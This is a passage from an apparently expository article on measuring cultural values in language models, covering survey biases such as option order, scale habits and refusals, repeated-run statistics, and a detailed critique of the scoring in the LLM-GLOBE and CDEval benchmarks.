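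More recent models' answers still depend on the order of the options. Chetvergov and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders and found a significant position effect in all 18 of the model set-ups with enough usable answers. Ten favoured the first option and eight favoured the second. The share of answers choosing the first option ranged from 39% to 66%, and a typical model was about 7 or 8 percentage points away from an even split.

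The standard remedy is to present the options in both orders equally often and average the results, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does after finding that a small model favoured options later in the list. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can reverse the options automatically, and can also add or remove a middle answer or a "don't know" option. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't show that the model has a stable opinion. If a model answers 2 in one order and 6 in the other, the average of 4 describes neither answer, and the researcher should report the disagreement. The number of options also matters. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to opinion questions matched people's much less well on two-point scales, while results were fairly stable from four points upwards.

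Wording and tone also affect models' answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from values surveys, with 30 different introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one version of each question ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they added the variation across introductions to the random variation and divided the sum by the spread between models' average answers. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models.

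The question about respect for authority, the closest of the ten to power distance, was one of the steadier ones. Its median ratio was 0.42, although it exceeded 1 for a third of the models. A more varied set of models would lower the ratio even if the noise stayed the same. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the World Values Survey map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

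### Scale use, midpoints and refusals

The worked example assumed that a model can be biased toward high or low numbers regardless of the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured this bias in 56 models, using questionnaires and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk.

Their method relies on reverse-scored items. For example, people who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool. Across about 21,000 people, average answers to the regular and reverse-scored items on anxiety and related traits had a correlation of −0.82. Across the models, the correlation was +0.68, so a model that gave high numbers for worrying also tended to give high numbers for keeping cool.

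If F is a model's average raw answer to the normally scored items, R its average raw answer to the reverse-scored ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

leaning = m + (F − R)/2

habit = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 7, a model with F = 5.5 and R = 4.5 has a leaning of 4.5, just above the midpoint, and a tendency to choose answers one point too high. Meyer and colleagues found that such tendencies explained 81–90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The models' shares are high partly because their leanings were so similar, so they don't mean that 81–90% of any one model's score is error. The tendency was also present in the ten proprietary models, but it was weaker than in the open-weight ones. Some models' answers were too high and others' too low, so no single correction would suit them all.

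Meyer and colleagues didn't test cultural questionnaires, but GLOBE's scales look vulnerable. All three "as is" items for assertiveness are reverse-scored. With no forward-scored items to compare them with, a researcher can't separate a model's leaning on assertiveness from a habit of choosing certain numbers. A model that has no leaning and answers 5 to every item would score 3 after reversal, which makes it appear less assertive than the average society by more than three standard deviations. On power distance, four of the five "as is" items are reverse-scored, so the same model would score 3.4. That is lower than any society GLOBE surveyed, and a researcher might well report that the model is strongly egalitarian.

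Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the printed scale on half of the items might solve this without new questions, but nobody has tested it. They found that reversing the scale on all items at once doesn't help.

Midpoint answers can also mislead. When Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to a Qwen model, 40% of its answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. On GLOBE's scales, a model that always chose the midpoint, 4, would score 4.0 on everything. The average "as is" score for assertiveness is 4.14, so the model would seem culturally typical on that measure even though it gave every question the same answer.

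Refusals leave gaps in the data, and these gaps are rarely random. In the same direct test, a Llama model refused 10% of the time when told simply to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% of the time when given a more detailed profile. One of Nguyen and Ahmad's models refused every version of the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and another refused the one on national pride. A researcher who drops these questions can compare the model with countries only on less contentious ones. Filling the gaps with midpoints would be worse, because it makes a refusal look like a stable, moderate view. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also hide the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get around one model's refusals, and this became their noisiest question. With the survey's own wording ("How important is God"), the question's median ratio of noise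 to differences between models fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Do the formats agree?

If the formats all measured the same leaning, a model would have a similar profile in each. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this with 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to AI policy, and 35 set-ups of open-weight models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs and wrote a free answer. The researchers then ranked ten broad values by how strongly the models expressed them in each format. Power, meaning the desire for status and control over others, came last in both the choices and the free answers.

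The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, and 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers. The models also filled in a standard 40-item values questionnaire, and their results had a median correlation of only 0.037 with the same model's free answers.

In one situation, about a divorce, the advice GLM-4.7 favored depended on the format. It gave its highest rating to the advice to focus on personal growth and build a support network. When it chose between responses in pairs, a different response won every time. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce attorney and a plan for regaining control.

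The figure of 0.037 somewhat overstates the conflict. It comes from only 14 set-ups. The questionnaire also describes people in general terms while the free answers concern particular situations, so the subject changed along with the format. The values found in free text also depend on the scoring method. The figure of 0.43 is a fairer comparison because the models rated and wrote about the same situations, but it is still modest. A researcher can't assume that a model with a low power distance score on a questionnaire would advise the junior engineer to speak up.

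Base models are hard to survey in any of these formats except free text. Of the 15 base set-ups in the study, only one gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare the two. This makes it hard to tell whether a leaning was present before post-training.

### Why 25 runs are not 25 respondents

Suppose a researcher asks a model the assertiveness questions 25 times, and the score is 4 in 24 runs and 5 in one. The average is 4.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A standard test treats the runs as independent and divides 0.2 by the square root of 25, which gives a standard error of 0.04. The American "should be" score of 4.36 is eight standard errors away, so the difference is highly significant. But the test only shows that the model answers consistently when the questions are presented the same way. If reversing the options would move the answer to 5, which is above the American score,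 the result is not evidence that the model favors less assertiveness than Americans do.

Running a model 20 times doesn't satisfy the VSM13 manual's requirement of 20 respondents, because every run draws from the same set of probabilities. Managers who answer a survey differ in age, employer and experience, so the spread of their answers gives some information about their society. Zhang and colleagues examined the spread of answers in 21 of their models and found that 11 varied less than the population of any country in the World Values Survey. Giving each run a different persona adds variety, but *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that answers from personas based on real people's demographics still behave poorly as survey data.

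Researchers can estimate how many independent answers a set of repeated answers is worth by dividing the total by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. In GYROval, most models ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable word, and the median ρ was 0.985. With 30 runs the divisor is 29.6, so 6,720 answers to 224 scenarios are worth about 227 independent answers, or roughly one per scenario. By the same formula, 25 runs of one question are worth about one answer. At higher temperatures the runs differ more and give a better estimate of the model's average, but they still don't show how it would answer other questions.

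The choice of unit of analysis can reverse a study's conclusion. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Russian and tested each model for a difference between the languages on each axis, 22 tests in all. When they counted every answer separately, 11 differences were significant after correction for the number of tests, but none were when they counted each scenario once.

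The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to generalize to other questions should count questions, and one who wants to make a claim about language models in general should count models, though most studies include only a few. More runs are a poor use of money in either case. Didenko and colleagues cite one estimate that going from 1 run to 20 raises a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. The money would be better spent on presenting the answer options in both orders or adding questions.

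### Rankings hold up better than levels

GYROval offers the best evidence on whether anything stays put when the conditions change. Its designers ranked the twenty models separately within each role and each theme, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W. If there are m rankings of n models and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

To find S, the researcher adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and adds them. For three models and two rankings that agree, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8 and W is 1. If the top two models swap places in the second ranking, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, S is 6 and W is 0.75. If the second ranking reverses the first, all the totals are 4 and W is 0. Random rankings give a W of 1/m on average, so the baseline for W depends on m, the number of rankings compared.

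| What changed | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All eight values are clearly above chance, but the absolute scores varied a lot with the model's role and the scenario's theme. Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.57 when the model acted as an agent and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behaviour, a gap of 22% of the scale. The gap between scientific and family themes was 21%. Each role and theme has its own scenarios, so some of this variation may come from the scenarios themselves. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing which mix of scenarios produced it.

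The rankings are stable only at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and one went from 19th to 4th. On the sacred–secular axis, a W of 0.51 across roles corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings from two roles.

A design flaw could also make the rankings look steadier than they are. The options always appeared in the same order, and the emancipative or secular one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the designers could classify automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore rank high in every role and theme. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it included.

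A ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any one model's score, but it can still be wrong. A distortion that affects all models equally, such as a theme that draws emancipative answers from all of them, doesn't change the ranking, but one that differs between models can. The habits in using response scales that Meyer and colleagues measured differ a lot between models. A large gap between two models is credible if the researcher used both option orders and a balance of normal and reverse-scored items, but a small gap usually isn't.

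Comparing models with countries relies on the weaker kind of evidence, because a country's score is an absolute level. Didenko and colleagues do not place their models on the World Values Survey map, because the models' scores are shares of choices, while a country's coordinates come from standardized survey answers. GLOBE's items do allow scores in the same units, but it still takes much more evidence to show that a model is closer to the United States than to China than to show that it scores well above another model on power distance.

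## What happens when models answer the GLOBE questions?

In an early study, *From Bytes to Biases*, Messner, Greene and Matalone (2023) gave GLOBE's 39 "as is" items to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Companies have long since replaced both systems, so the results are now historical, but the study is simple and the researchers published enough detail for anyone to check their arithmetic.

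### ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

Each prompt began by explaining that the question was about how society is, not how it should be. Messner and colleagues preferred these "as is" items because they hoped that a language model has no desires, which would make questions about ideals less suitable. They also changed "In this society" to "In society" and named no country, so it is unclear which society the answers described. They ran the questionnaire 25 times, averaged the answers and flipped the reverse-scored items. Their published item averages reproduce their final scores only after flipping, which shows that they did this step correctly.

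The power distance items, after flipping, came out as follows. A high number always means more power distance.

| "As is" item for power distance | ChatGPT | Bard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence comes from position rather than ability | 5.00 | 3.17 |
| Followers are expected to obey without question | 2.84 | 3.96 |
| Powerful people try to increase social distance | 3.00 | 4.38 |
| Rank has special privileges | 5.50 | 5.00 |
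| Power is concentrated at the top | 4.88 | 5.33 |
| Average | 4.24 | 4.37 |

The two chatbots' averages are close, but their answers to the individual questions differ. ChatGPT's answers described a society in which position brings influence and privileges but followers are expected to question their leaders. Bard's answers put less weight on position and more on obedience. Both averages are more than two standard deviations below GLOBE's worldwide "as is" average of 5.16, so both sets of answers described a less hierarchical society than managers in most countries did.

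On assertiveness, ChatGPT scored 3.27 and Bard 4.04. ChatGPT's score is low even compared with China's "as is" score of 3.77. Bard's is close to the worldwide average of 4.14, but this probably means very little, mainly because Bard chose the midpoint, 4, almost every time on all three items. It was also Bard's most common answer on 30 of the 39 questions. Messner and colleagues had tried telling the chatbots what a 4 stood for, but they dropped the explanation because the chatbots then very often answered exactly 4, and Bard still favored 4 without it.

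Measured by Euclidean distance over all nine GLOBE dimensions, ChatGPT was closest to Finland (1.21), French-speaking Switzerland (1.29), English-speaking Canada (1.47), China (1.54) and Australia (1.55). Bard was closest to Australia (0.70), English-speaking Canada (0.73), the United States (0.88), the indigenous population of South Africa (0.91) and Israel (0.96). Hungary, Russia, Greece, Morocco and Guatemala were the five societies farthest from both chatbots. The distance between the two chatbots was 1.39, so ChatGPT was closer to Finland than to Bard. Comparing the angles between profiles instead of the distances made Malaysia the nearest society to ChatGPT.

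They also ran a regression over GLOBE's 62 societies, in which both chatbots were closer to countries where English is a main language, by 0.42 points for ChatGPT and 0.50 for Bard, and closer to countries with competitive economies. These distances cover all nine GLOBE dimensions, so they don't show that the chatbots had an English-speaking country's attitude to hierarchy and toughness. On power distance and assertiveness alone, ChatGPT was about 1.4 from the United States and 0.9 from China, while Bard was about 0.7 from each. These two dimensions account for roughly two thirds of Bard's squared distance from the United States, so its overall closeness to that country came from the other seven.

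The researchers repeated the test in French. ChatGPT's power distance score fell from 4.24 to 3.60, and its assertiveness score rose from 3.27 to 4.10. Bard's scores changed less, with power distance falling from 4.37 to 4.05 and assertiveness from 4.04 to 3.92. The researchers considered their overall results robust because the regression gave the same pattern, but ChatGPT's 0.83 shift in assertiveness is more than two standard deviations of the scores across societies.

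Some of the shift may come from the translation, which used GLOBE's French questionnaire as a reference. The English item uses the word "assertive", but the French one uses "ont de l'assurance" (are self-assured), which is closer to confidence than to assertiveness in GLOBE's sense. The opposite of "dominant" became "soumis" (submissive) instead of "non-dominant". In the power distance items, "followers" and "leaders" became subordinates and their boss, and the item on influence mentions contributions to the company instead of society. A chatbot could therefore answer the French questions differently without having different leanings in French.

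### How LLM-GLOBE works

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test to compare American and Chinese models. The test covered Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the US, and Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Ernie 4.0, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-14b from China.

One half of the benchmark consists of 75 closed items from GLOBE. Before each item, the prompt gives the model a job, because GLOBE had found that industry, organization and role influence people's answers. There are 163 combinations of industry and company type, and three ranks (entry-level employee, middle manager and executive). This makes 489 jobs and 36,675 prompts, each of which every model answered three times. Because the same 75 items are used with every job, a model that misunderstands an item about rank and privilege can repeat the mistake across all 489 jobs. The example prompt in the paper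 also explains that 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", the kind of hint that Messner and colleagues had dropped.

The other half consists of 900 open scenarios, 100 per dimension. The researchers wrote ten for each dimension and had GPT-4 write the other 90. The model has to give a decision and a short explanation for each scenario. The Chinese models received the scenarios in Chinese and the American models in English.

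A jury of four models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) then scored the answers. Each juror read an answer alongside a list of the traits of societies that are high or low on the dimension, and gave it a score from 1 to 7. Under the published sample rubric, an answer gets a 4 if it shows no preference, a 3 or a 5 if it leans slightly one way while acknowledging the strengths of the other side, and a 1 or a 7 only if it leans strongly and endorses that position. The score therefore depends partly on how much a model hedges, so two models that would make the same decision can score differently if one tends to mention the other side's advantages.

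To turn four scores into one, Karinshak and colleagues asked human raters, who included English and Chinese speakers, to score 216 of the answers. They used 144 of these to fit a regression, which finds the weights that bring the combined score as close as possible to the human one. The result was

S = 0.619G + 0.433C − 0.016E + 0.014Q − 0.372L + b

where G, C, E and Q are the scores from GPT-4, Claude, Ernie and Qwen, L is 1 if the answer is in Chinese and 0 if it is in English, and b is a constant. On the other 72 answers, the combined score was off by 0.64 points on average and explained 88% of the variation in the human scores, which is good for a task like this.

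The weights for Ernie and Qwen are practically zero. The jury included two American and two Chinese models, but the final score comes almost entirely from the American ones. GPT-4 also wrote most of the scenarios, answered them and has the largest weight in the scoring.

### The newcomer and the senior leader

One of the power distance scenarios is close to the roof example. The model has recently joined a company and attends a meeting where a very experienced senior leader presents the plan for the coming year. The model notices a problem in the plan, and the question is whether it would say anything.

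GPT-4's answer was to speak up, because a different perspective might prevent problems. Its approach included considering a private conversation, offering a solution and showing that it was still there to learn. Ernie 4.0's answer was also to speak up, at a suitable time and in a respectful, professional manner. The answer included an opening line that addresses the leader by title and presents the objection as a request for advice, with the explanation that this lets the leader save face.

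Karinshak and colleagues read both answers as low in power distance, since both favor approaching the leader, and as evidence that the American and Chinese models share this value. That seems fair for the decision itself. But both answers are also very deferential, and Ernie's concern for face would suit a hierarchical office. The scenario also makes speaking up easy, because nobody has dismissed the newcomer's point and nothing suggests that the leader punishes criticism. The junior engineer's choice is harder because it comes after the department head has said no.

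### What LLM-GLOBE found

The table gives the averages for each group of models and the human scores that the researchers used as baselines.

| | Chinese models | US models | Baseline, China | Baseline, US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance, closed items | 4.70 | 3.41 | 3.10 | 2.85 |
| Power distance, open scenarios | 2.53 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 2.85 |
| Assertiveness, closed items | 4.93 | 3.39 | 5.44 | 4.32 |
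| Assertiveness, open scenarios | 3.94 | 4.29 | 5.44 | 4.32 |

With closed items, the Chinese models look much more hierarchical and assertive than the American ones. With open scenarios, the difference in power distance almost disappears (0.08 points, not statistically significant), and the American models score 0.35 points higher on assertiveness.

GLM-4 is the most extreme case. It had the highest closed score for power distance of all eight models, 6.44, and the second-lowest open score, 2.19. It gave high numbers throughout, averaging above 5 on all nine dimensions. Without GLM-4, the Chinese average on closed power distance drops from 4.70 to 4.12, and the gap to the American models shrinks from 1.29 to 0.71.

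Karinshak and colleagues concluded that the closed scores partly reflect how each model uses the scale, and they advised caution in interpreting them. They prefer the open results, arguing that the models agree more closely with one another there and that written answers don't depend on how a model uses a numerical scale. The closer agreement is plausible because the models' training data probably overlaps a lot.

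The second argument is stronger than the first. Agreement between models is some evidence that a test works, but the open scores could also agree because the same two jurors produced nearly all of them. Still, other research supports caution about closed items. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) compared four ways of asking about cultural values: forced choices, forced choices in reverse order, forced open answers and completely unconstrained answers. The models' answers changed considerably with the degree of constraint, and the unconstrained ones tended to match the cultures in question more closely.

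All eight models scored between 2.11 and 3.05 on power distance in the open scenarios, well below the midpoint. This is probably the most reliable result in LLM-GLOBE, since it holds for every model and doesn't depend on a small difference between groups. When a scenario called for a decision about a boss or a rule, the models usually gave the more egalitarian answer.

The comparison with the human baselines is less reliable. For example, assertiveness is the only dimension on which the American models' open score matched the baseline (4.29 against 4.32). But the managers circled numbers on a questionnaire, while the models wrote advice that other models scored with a rubric. A rubric score of 4.3 means an answer leans very slightly towards assertiveness, whereas a GLOBE score of 4.3 means the managers' answers averaged near the middle of three scales, one of which was about aggression. There's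 no particular reason the two scores should be on the same scale, so the match could be a coincidence.

### The baselines are "should be" scores

Another problem is that the baselines are GLOBE's "should be" scores. They are all within 0.1 points of those that Shi and Wang reproduce, and the differences probably come from GLOBE's correction for response bias. For power distance, the baselines are far from the "as is" scores. *Descriptive Statistics of GLOBE Cultural Practices* gives the United States an "as is" score of 4.88, compared with a baseline of 2.85 in LLM-GLOBE.

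The sample closed item, however, is an "as is" item. It asks the model to agree or disagree that orderliness and consistency are stressed "in this organization", even at the expense of innovation. If the power distance items have the same form, a model that agrees that rank has its privileges is describing its imaginary company, and LLM-GLOBE compares this description with what managers wanted. The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the closed results:

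| Closed items | Model average | Difference from "should be" baseline | Difference from "as is" score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance, Chinese models | 4.70 | +1.60 | −0.32 |
| Power distance, US models | 3.41 | +0.56 | −1.51 |
| Assertiveness, Chinese models | 4.93 | −0.51 | +1.16 |
| Assertiveness, US models | 3.39 | −0.93 | −1.11 |

LLM-GLOBE singles out power distance as a dimension on which the Chinese models and Chinese people are on opposite sides of the midpoint. On the "as is" score, Chinese people are on the same side as the models and only 0.32 points away. Using the "as is" score as the baseline also makes the Chinese models more assertive than the baseline instead of less. The "as is" differences use Shi and Wang's figures.

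The words "this organization" also matter because the country scores come only from managers who answered about their society. A manager can easily think his firm is less hierarchical than his country. GLOBE's societal questionnaire has 78 items, not 75, which also suggests that LLM-GLOBE used the organizational version, at least in part. If the closed items do ask about organizations, neither societal baseline is the right one.

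For the open scenarios, the "should be" scores are a more reasonable choice, though still not an ideal one.

### Were the closed answers flipped?

A simpler mistake could have affected the closed results even more. Karinshak and colleagues define 7 as high on a dimension, but in their sample item, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", so the answers to it need to be flipped. Yet they write that once a model has given its number, "no further steps are required to score the response". Taken literally, this means they didn't flip any answers.

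One way to check is to flip the published averages and see whether they look more sensible, and for the American models they do. Seven of the nine dimensions move closer to the baseline, one stays at the same distance and power distance moves away. The average difference falls from 1.68 to 0.63 points. For example, the models' closed score for performance orientation (how much a society rewards achievement) goes from 2.35 to 5.66, against a baseline of 6.14. Future orientation goes from 2.82 to 5.18, against 5.31, and institutional collectivism goes from 3.83 to 4.17, which matches the baseline exactly.

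Flipping moves the power distance score away from the "should be" baseline because that baseline is only 2.85. The flipped score is 4.59, which is close to the "as is" score of 4.88. This one exception would therefore make sense if the items were unflipped and were also about how things are.

The American models' open answers suggest the same thing. They scored 6.29 on humane orientation, meaning kindness and generosity, in the open scenarios but only 2.97 on the closed items. It is hard to believe that models that give such kind advice would describe or endorse such an unkind workplace. If the closed scale were reversed, the score would be 5.03.

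The Chinese models don't fit this explanation. Flipping their averages moves seven of the nine dimensions further from the baseline and raises the average difference from 0.82 to 1.37. GLM-4's tendency to answer with high numbers accounts for some of this, and the other three Chinese models may have had a weaker form of the same tendency. The researchers may also have reworded or flipped some items without mentioning it. The published averages aren't enough to settle the question, and anyone who wants to use the benchmark should rescore the raw answers.

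Whether the researchers flipped the reversed items matters most for assertiveness, because the averages there can be corrected exactly. In the GLOBE Project's list of societal items, all six assertiveness items, three "as is" and three "should be", put the forceful word at 1. If LLM-GLOBE's items follow this pattern and the researchers didn't flip them, the correct closed-item averages are 8 minus the reported ones, or 3.07 for the Chinese models and 4.61 for the American ones, instead of 4.93 and 3.39. The American models would then be more assertive with closed items too, as they are in the open scenarios and as American managers are in GLOBE's "as is" scores, and much of the conflict between LLM-GLOBE's two formats on assertiveness would be due to a scoring error.

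For power distance, the flip is only approximate because one item in five runs in the opposite direction. Flipping the averages gives 3.30 for the Chinese models and 4.59 for the American ones, which would make the American models look more hierarchical. That seems no more believable than the original result. Because GLM-4's habits affect the average, we probably can't tell from the closed data which group accepts more hierarchy.

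### The jury's correction for Chinese

The open scores don't have this problem, but the comparison between the American and Chinese models depends heavily on one term in the jury's formula. The formula subtracts 0.372 points if an answer is in Chinese, so a Chinese answer scores lower than an English one even when all four jurors rate them the same.

The gap between the two groups on assertiveness was 0.352 points. Since every Chinese model answered in Chinese, removing the term means adding 0.372 to the Chinese average:

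| Open scenarios | Chinese models | US models | Chinese minus US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power distance, as published | 2.53 | 2.45 | +0.08 |
| Power distance, without the language term | 2.90 | 2.45 | +0.45 |
| Assertiveness, as published | 3.94 | 4.29 | −0.35 |
| Assertiveness, without the language term | 4.31 | 4.29 | +0.02 |

Both conclusions change. As published, the groups agree on power distance and differ on assertiveness. Without the language term, they agree on assertiveness and differ on power distance, with the Chinese models more hierarchical. The scores of individual models change in the same way. As published, all four American models are more assertive than all four Chinese ones, but without the term the two groups overlap. (This is only a rough check, because fitting the formula again without the term would also change the other weights.)

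The term may still be right. Karinshak and colleagues explain it only by saying that they wanted to weigh the language of the answer as well as the jurors' scores. They probably included it because jurors may score Chinese text differently than people do. A negative weight means that the human raters gave Chinese answers lower scores than the jurors' ratings would otherwise predict. If the human raters were right, subtracting 0.372 corrects a bias in the jury, and the published scores are better than the uncorrected ones.

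The correction is uncertain because the regression behind it used only 144 answers, about half of them presumably in Chinese. If the typical error was similar to the root-mean-square error on the test answers (0.81), the standard error of the language term is around 0.14, and the true correction could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6 points. The American models' lead on assertiveness would nearly vanish near the bottom of that range and be much larger near the top.

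The formula also applies the same correction to all nine dimensions. There is no obvious reason why jurors would misjudge Chinese answers about hierarchy by the same amount, or even in the same direction, as answers about saving for the future. An American model might not recognize that a polite Chinese phrase is a firm refusal, and so underestimate assertiveness. The same model might mistake ordinary courtesy towards a boss for respect for hierarchy, and overestimate power distance. The researchers had only 24 human-scored answers for estimating a separate correction for assertiveness, including the ones they kept for testing.

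The design also can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the model. All the Chinese text came from Chinese models, so the term may reflect the jurors' trouble with Chinese, their reaction to these models' style, or both. Researchers could have distinguished these explanations if both groups of models had answered in both languages. Until someone does this with more human raters, there is only weak support for the claims that American models are more assertive than Chinese ones and that the two groups have the same power distance.

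### A third test, with 27 items

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral-7b, a broad set of psychological tests that covered GLOBE's dimensions. Their questionnaire was shorter, with 27 items for the nine dimensions. Scores varied a lot between models. On assertiveness, for example, ChatGPT scored 5 and Mistral-7b scored 1.

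Mistral-7b's average of 1 means it gave the lowest possible score on every assertiveness item. No society in GLOBE's survey is close to 1, and the score seems to reflect a tendency to repeat one answer more than an assessment of how forceful people are. In the same benchmark, Mistral-7b scored exactly 3 out of 5 on every extraversion and neuroticism item, and ChatGPT also scored 3 on every extraversion item.

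Even ChatGPT's 5 is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say the items run from 1 to 7 in their text but from 1 to 5 in their overview of the datasets, so a 5 could be either one point above the midpoint or the maximum. The score also differs from the 3.27 that Messner and colleagues found for ChatGPT, although the questionnaires weren't the same and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

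Li and colleagues checked whether a model had a stable orientation by measuring how much its answers varied between items on the same dimension. The answers were consistent on some dimensions and varied widely on others, and the researchers took the wide variation as a sign of conflicting cultural orientations. However, consistency alone can't establish that an orientation is real, because a model that gives every item the same number is perfectly consistent.

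The study paired open scenarios with its personality items but not with the GLOBE items. One personality result is relevant to assertiveness because the extraversion scale includes the statement "Has an assertive personality". Mixtral-8x7b, a larger model from the same company as Mistral-7b, rated itself 2.14 out of 5 on that scale. When it described what it would do at a party full of strangers, two model raters gave it a 5.

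All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since run LLM-GLOBE on DeepSeek-R1, a newer Chinese model, but testing a newer model doesn't fix the problems with the benchmark's baselines or scoring.

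## Do tests built on Hofstede and other scales agree?

LLM-GLOBE's most reliable result was that the answers models write themselves favor equality over hierarchy. Most tests built on other scales find the same leaning. Their results agree much less on whether Chinese models' answers show more acceptance of hierarchy than American models' answers, and few of these tests measure assertiveness.

### Most models pick the egalitarian option

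For *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 2,953 short scenarios on Hofstede's six dimensions and checked them by hand. The scenarios cover seven areas of life, such as family and work, and each offers two courses of action. In the 512 scenarios on power distance, one option accepts hierarchy and the other rejects it.

Each model saw every scenario in six forms, made up of three question wordings with the two options in both orders. Wang and colleagues ran each form several times and recorded the share of runs in which the model chose the hierarchical option. They then combined the six shares:

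P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆

Here p₁ is the share for the first form and w₁ is its weight. A model's power distance score is the average of P over the scenarios, so 0 means that it always chose the egalitarian option and 1 that it always chose the hierarchical one. The forms are weighted because some wordings gave unstable results. With one wording, some models tended to answer "yes" whichever option came first. Didenko and colleagues note the drawback that the weights differ between models, so two models can effectively take different versions of the test.

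Most of the 17 models scored low on power distance. GPT-4 averaged 0.24 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.28. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan, scored highest at 0.54, which is very close to what a model with no preference would score. If the weights are equal, a model that always picks the first option scores 0.5, because it takes the hierarchical side in three forms and the egalitarian side in the other three. Random choices also give 0.5. Neither pattern would produce a score of 0.24, so the evidence that GPT-4 leans towards equality is much stronger than the evidence that Baichuan2 leans towards hierarchy.

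GPT-4's leaning also varied with the subject. It chose the hierarchical option 31% of the time in family scenarios, 19% at work and 16% in education. The test required it to choose a side, but Didenko and colleagues report that when they spot-checked six answers GPT-4 wrote freely, five favored neither side.

Wang and colleagues then divided the published scores for three countries by 100 and compared them with GPT-3.5's answers. The answers were closest to the United States' scores whether the questions were in English, German or Chinese. Dividing by 100 treats a PDI of 40 as equivalent to choosing the hierarchical option 40% of the time, and I can see no basis for that.

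Hofstede's scores include a constant that someone chose, and the share of choices that favor the boss depends on how difficult the scenarios make that choice.

### Three regions are too few to rank

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by comparing only ranks. Its researchers gave VSM13 to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and checked whether the models put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the same order as Hofstede's scores. In one version they asked the questions in English, Chinese and Arabic, with each language standing for its region. In the other they asked in English and used country prompts. They averaged each result over five runs.

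They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Three regions make three pairs, and if there are no ties,

τ = (a − b)/3

where a is the number of pairs in the right order and b the number in the wrong order. A tie changes the divisor. For example, two wrong pairs and one tied pair give −0.82.

| | PDI | MAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, three languages | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4, three languages | −0.82 | −0.33 |
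| Llama 2, country prompts | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, country prompts | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4, country prompts | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Only one of the ten values is positive, but this is weak evidence that the models did worse than chance, because a random order of three regions is exactly backwards one time in six. The VSM13 manual's minimum is ten countries.

The scoring is also in doubt. The paper ranks the United States first on individualism, where it scores highest, but also first on power distance, where it scores far below China. If the researchers ranked the models' scores from highest to lowest on both dimensions, every PDI value in the table has the wrong sign, and GPT-4's −0.82 should be +0.82. The mistake may be only in the text. The printed MAS formula has a similar problem, because it multiplies the second pair of questions by 25, where VSM13 uses 35. Until someone rescores the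 answers, these results are weak evidence about PDI or MAS.

### Are Chinese models more hierarchical?

All three of those models are American. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compared two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. It concluded that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed.

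They collected 1,534 debates from Kialo, a website where people debate statements such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and kept the 776 with at least three user votes. The four models then judged, once in English and once in Chinese, whether each statement was relevant to each of Hofstede's dimensions. They kept a statement for a dimension if at least four of the eight judgments were positive, which left 68 statements for power distance and 60 for masculinity. The same models then rated what agreeing with each statement would show, on a scale from −2 to +2 with no zero. For power distance, −2 meant strongly egalitarian and +2 strongly hierarchical. The median rating became the statement's score. For example, agreeing to abolish the US Electoral College counts as −1 on power distance.

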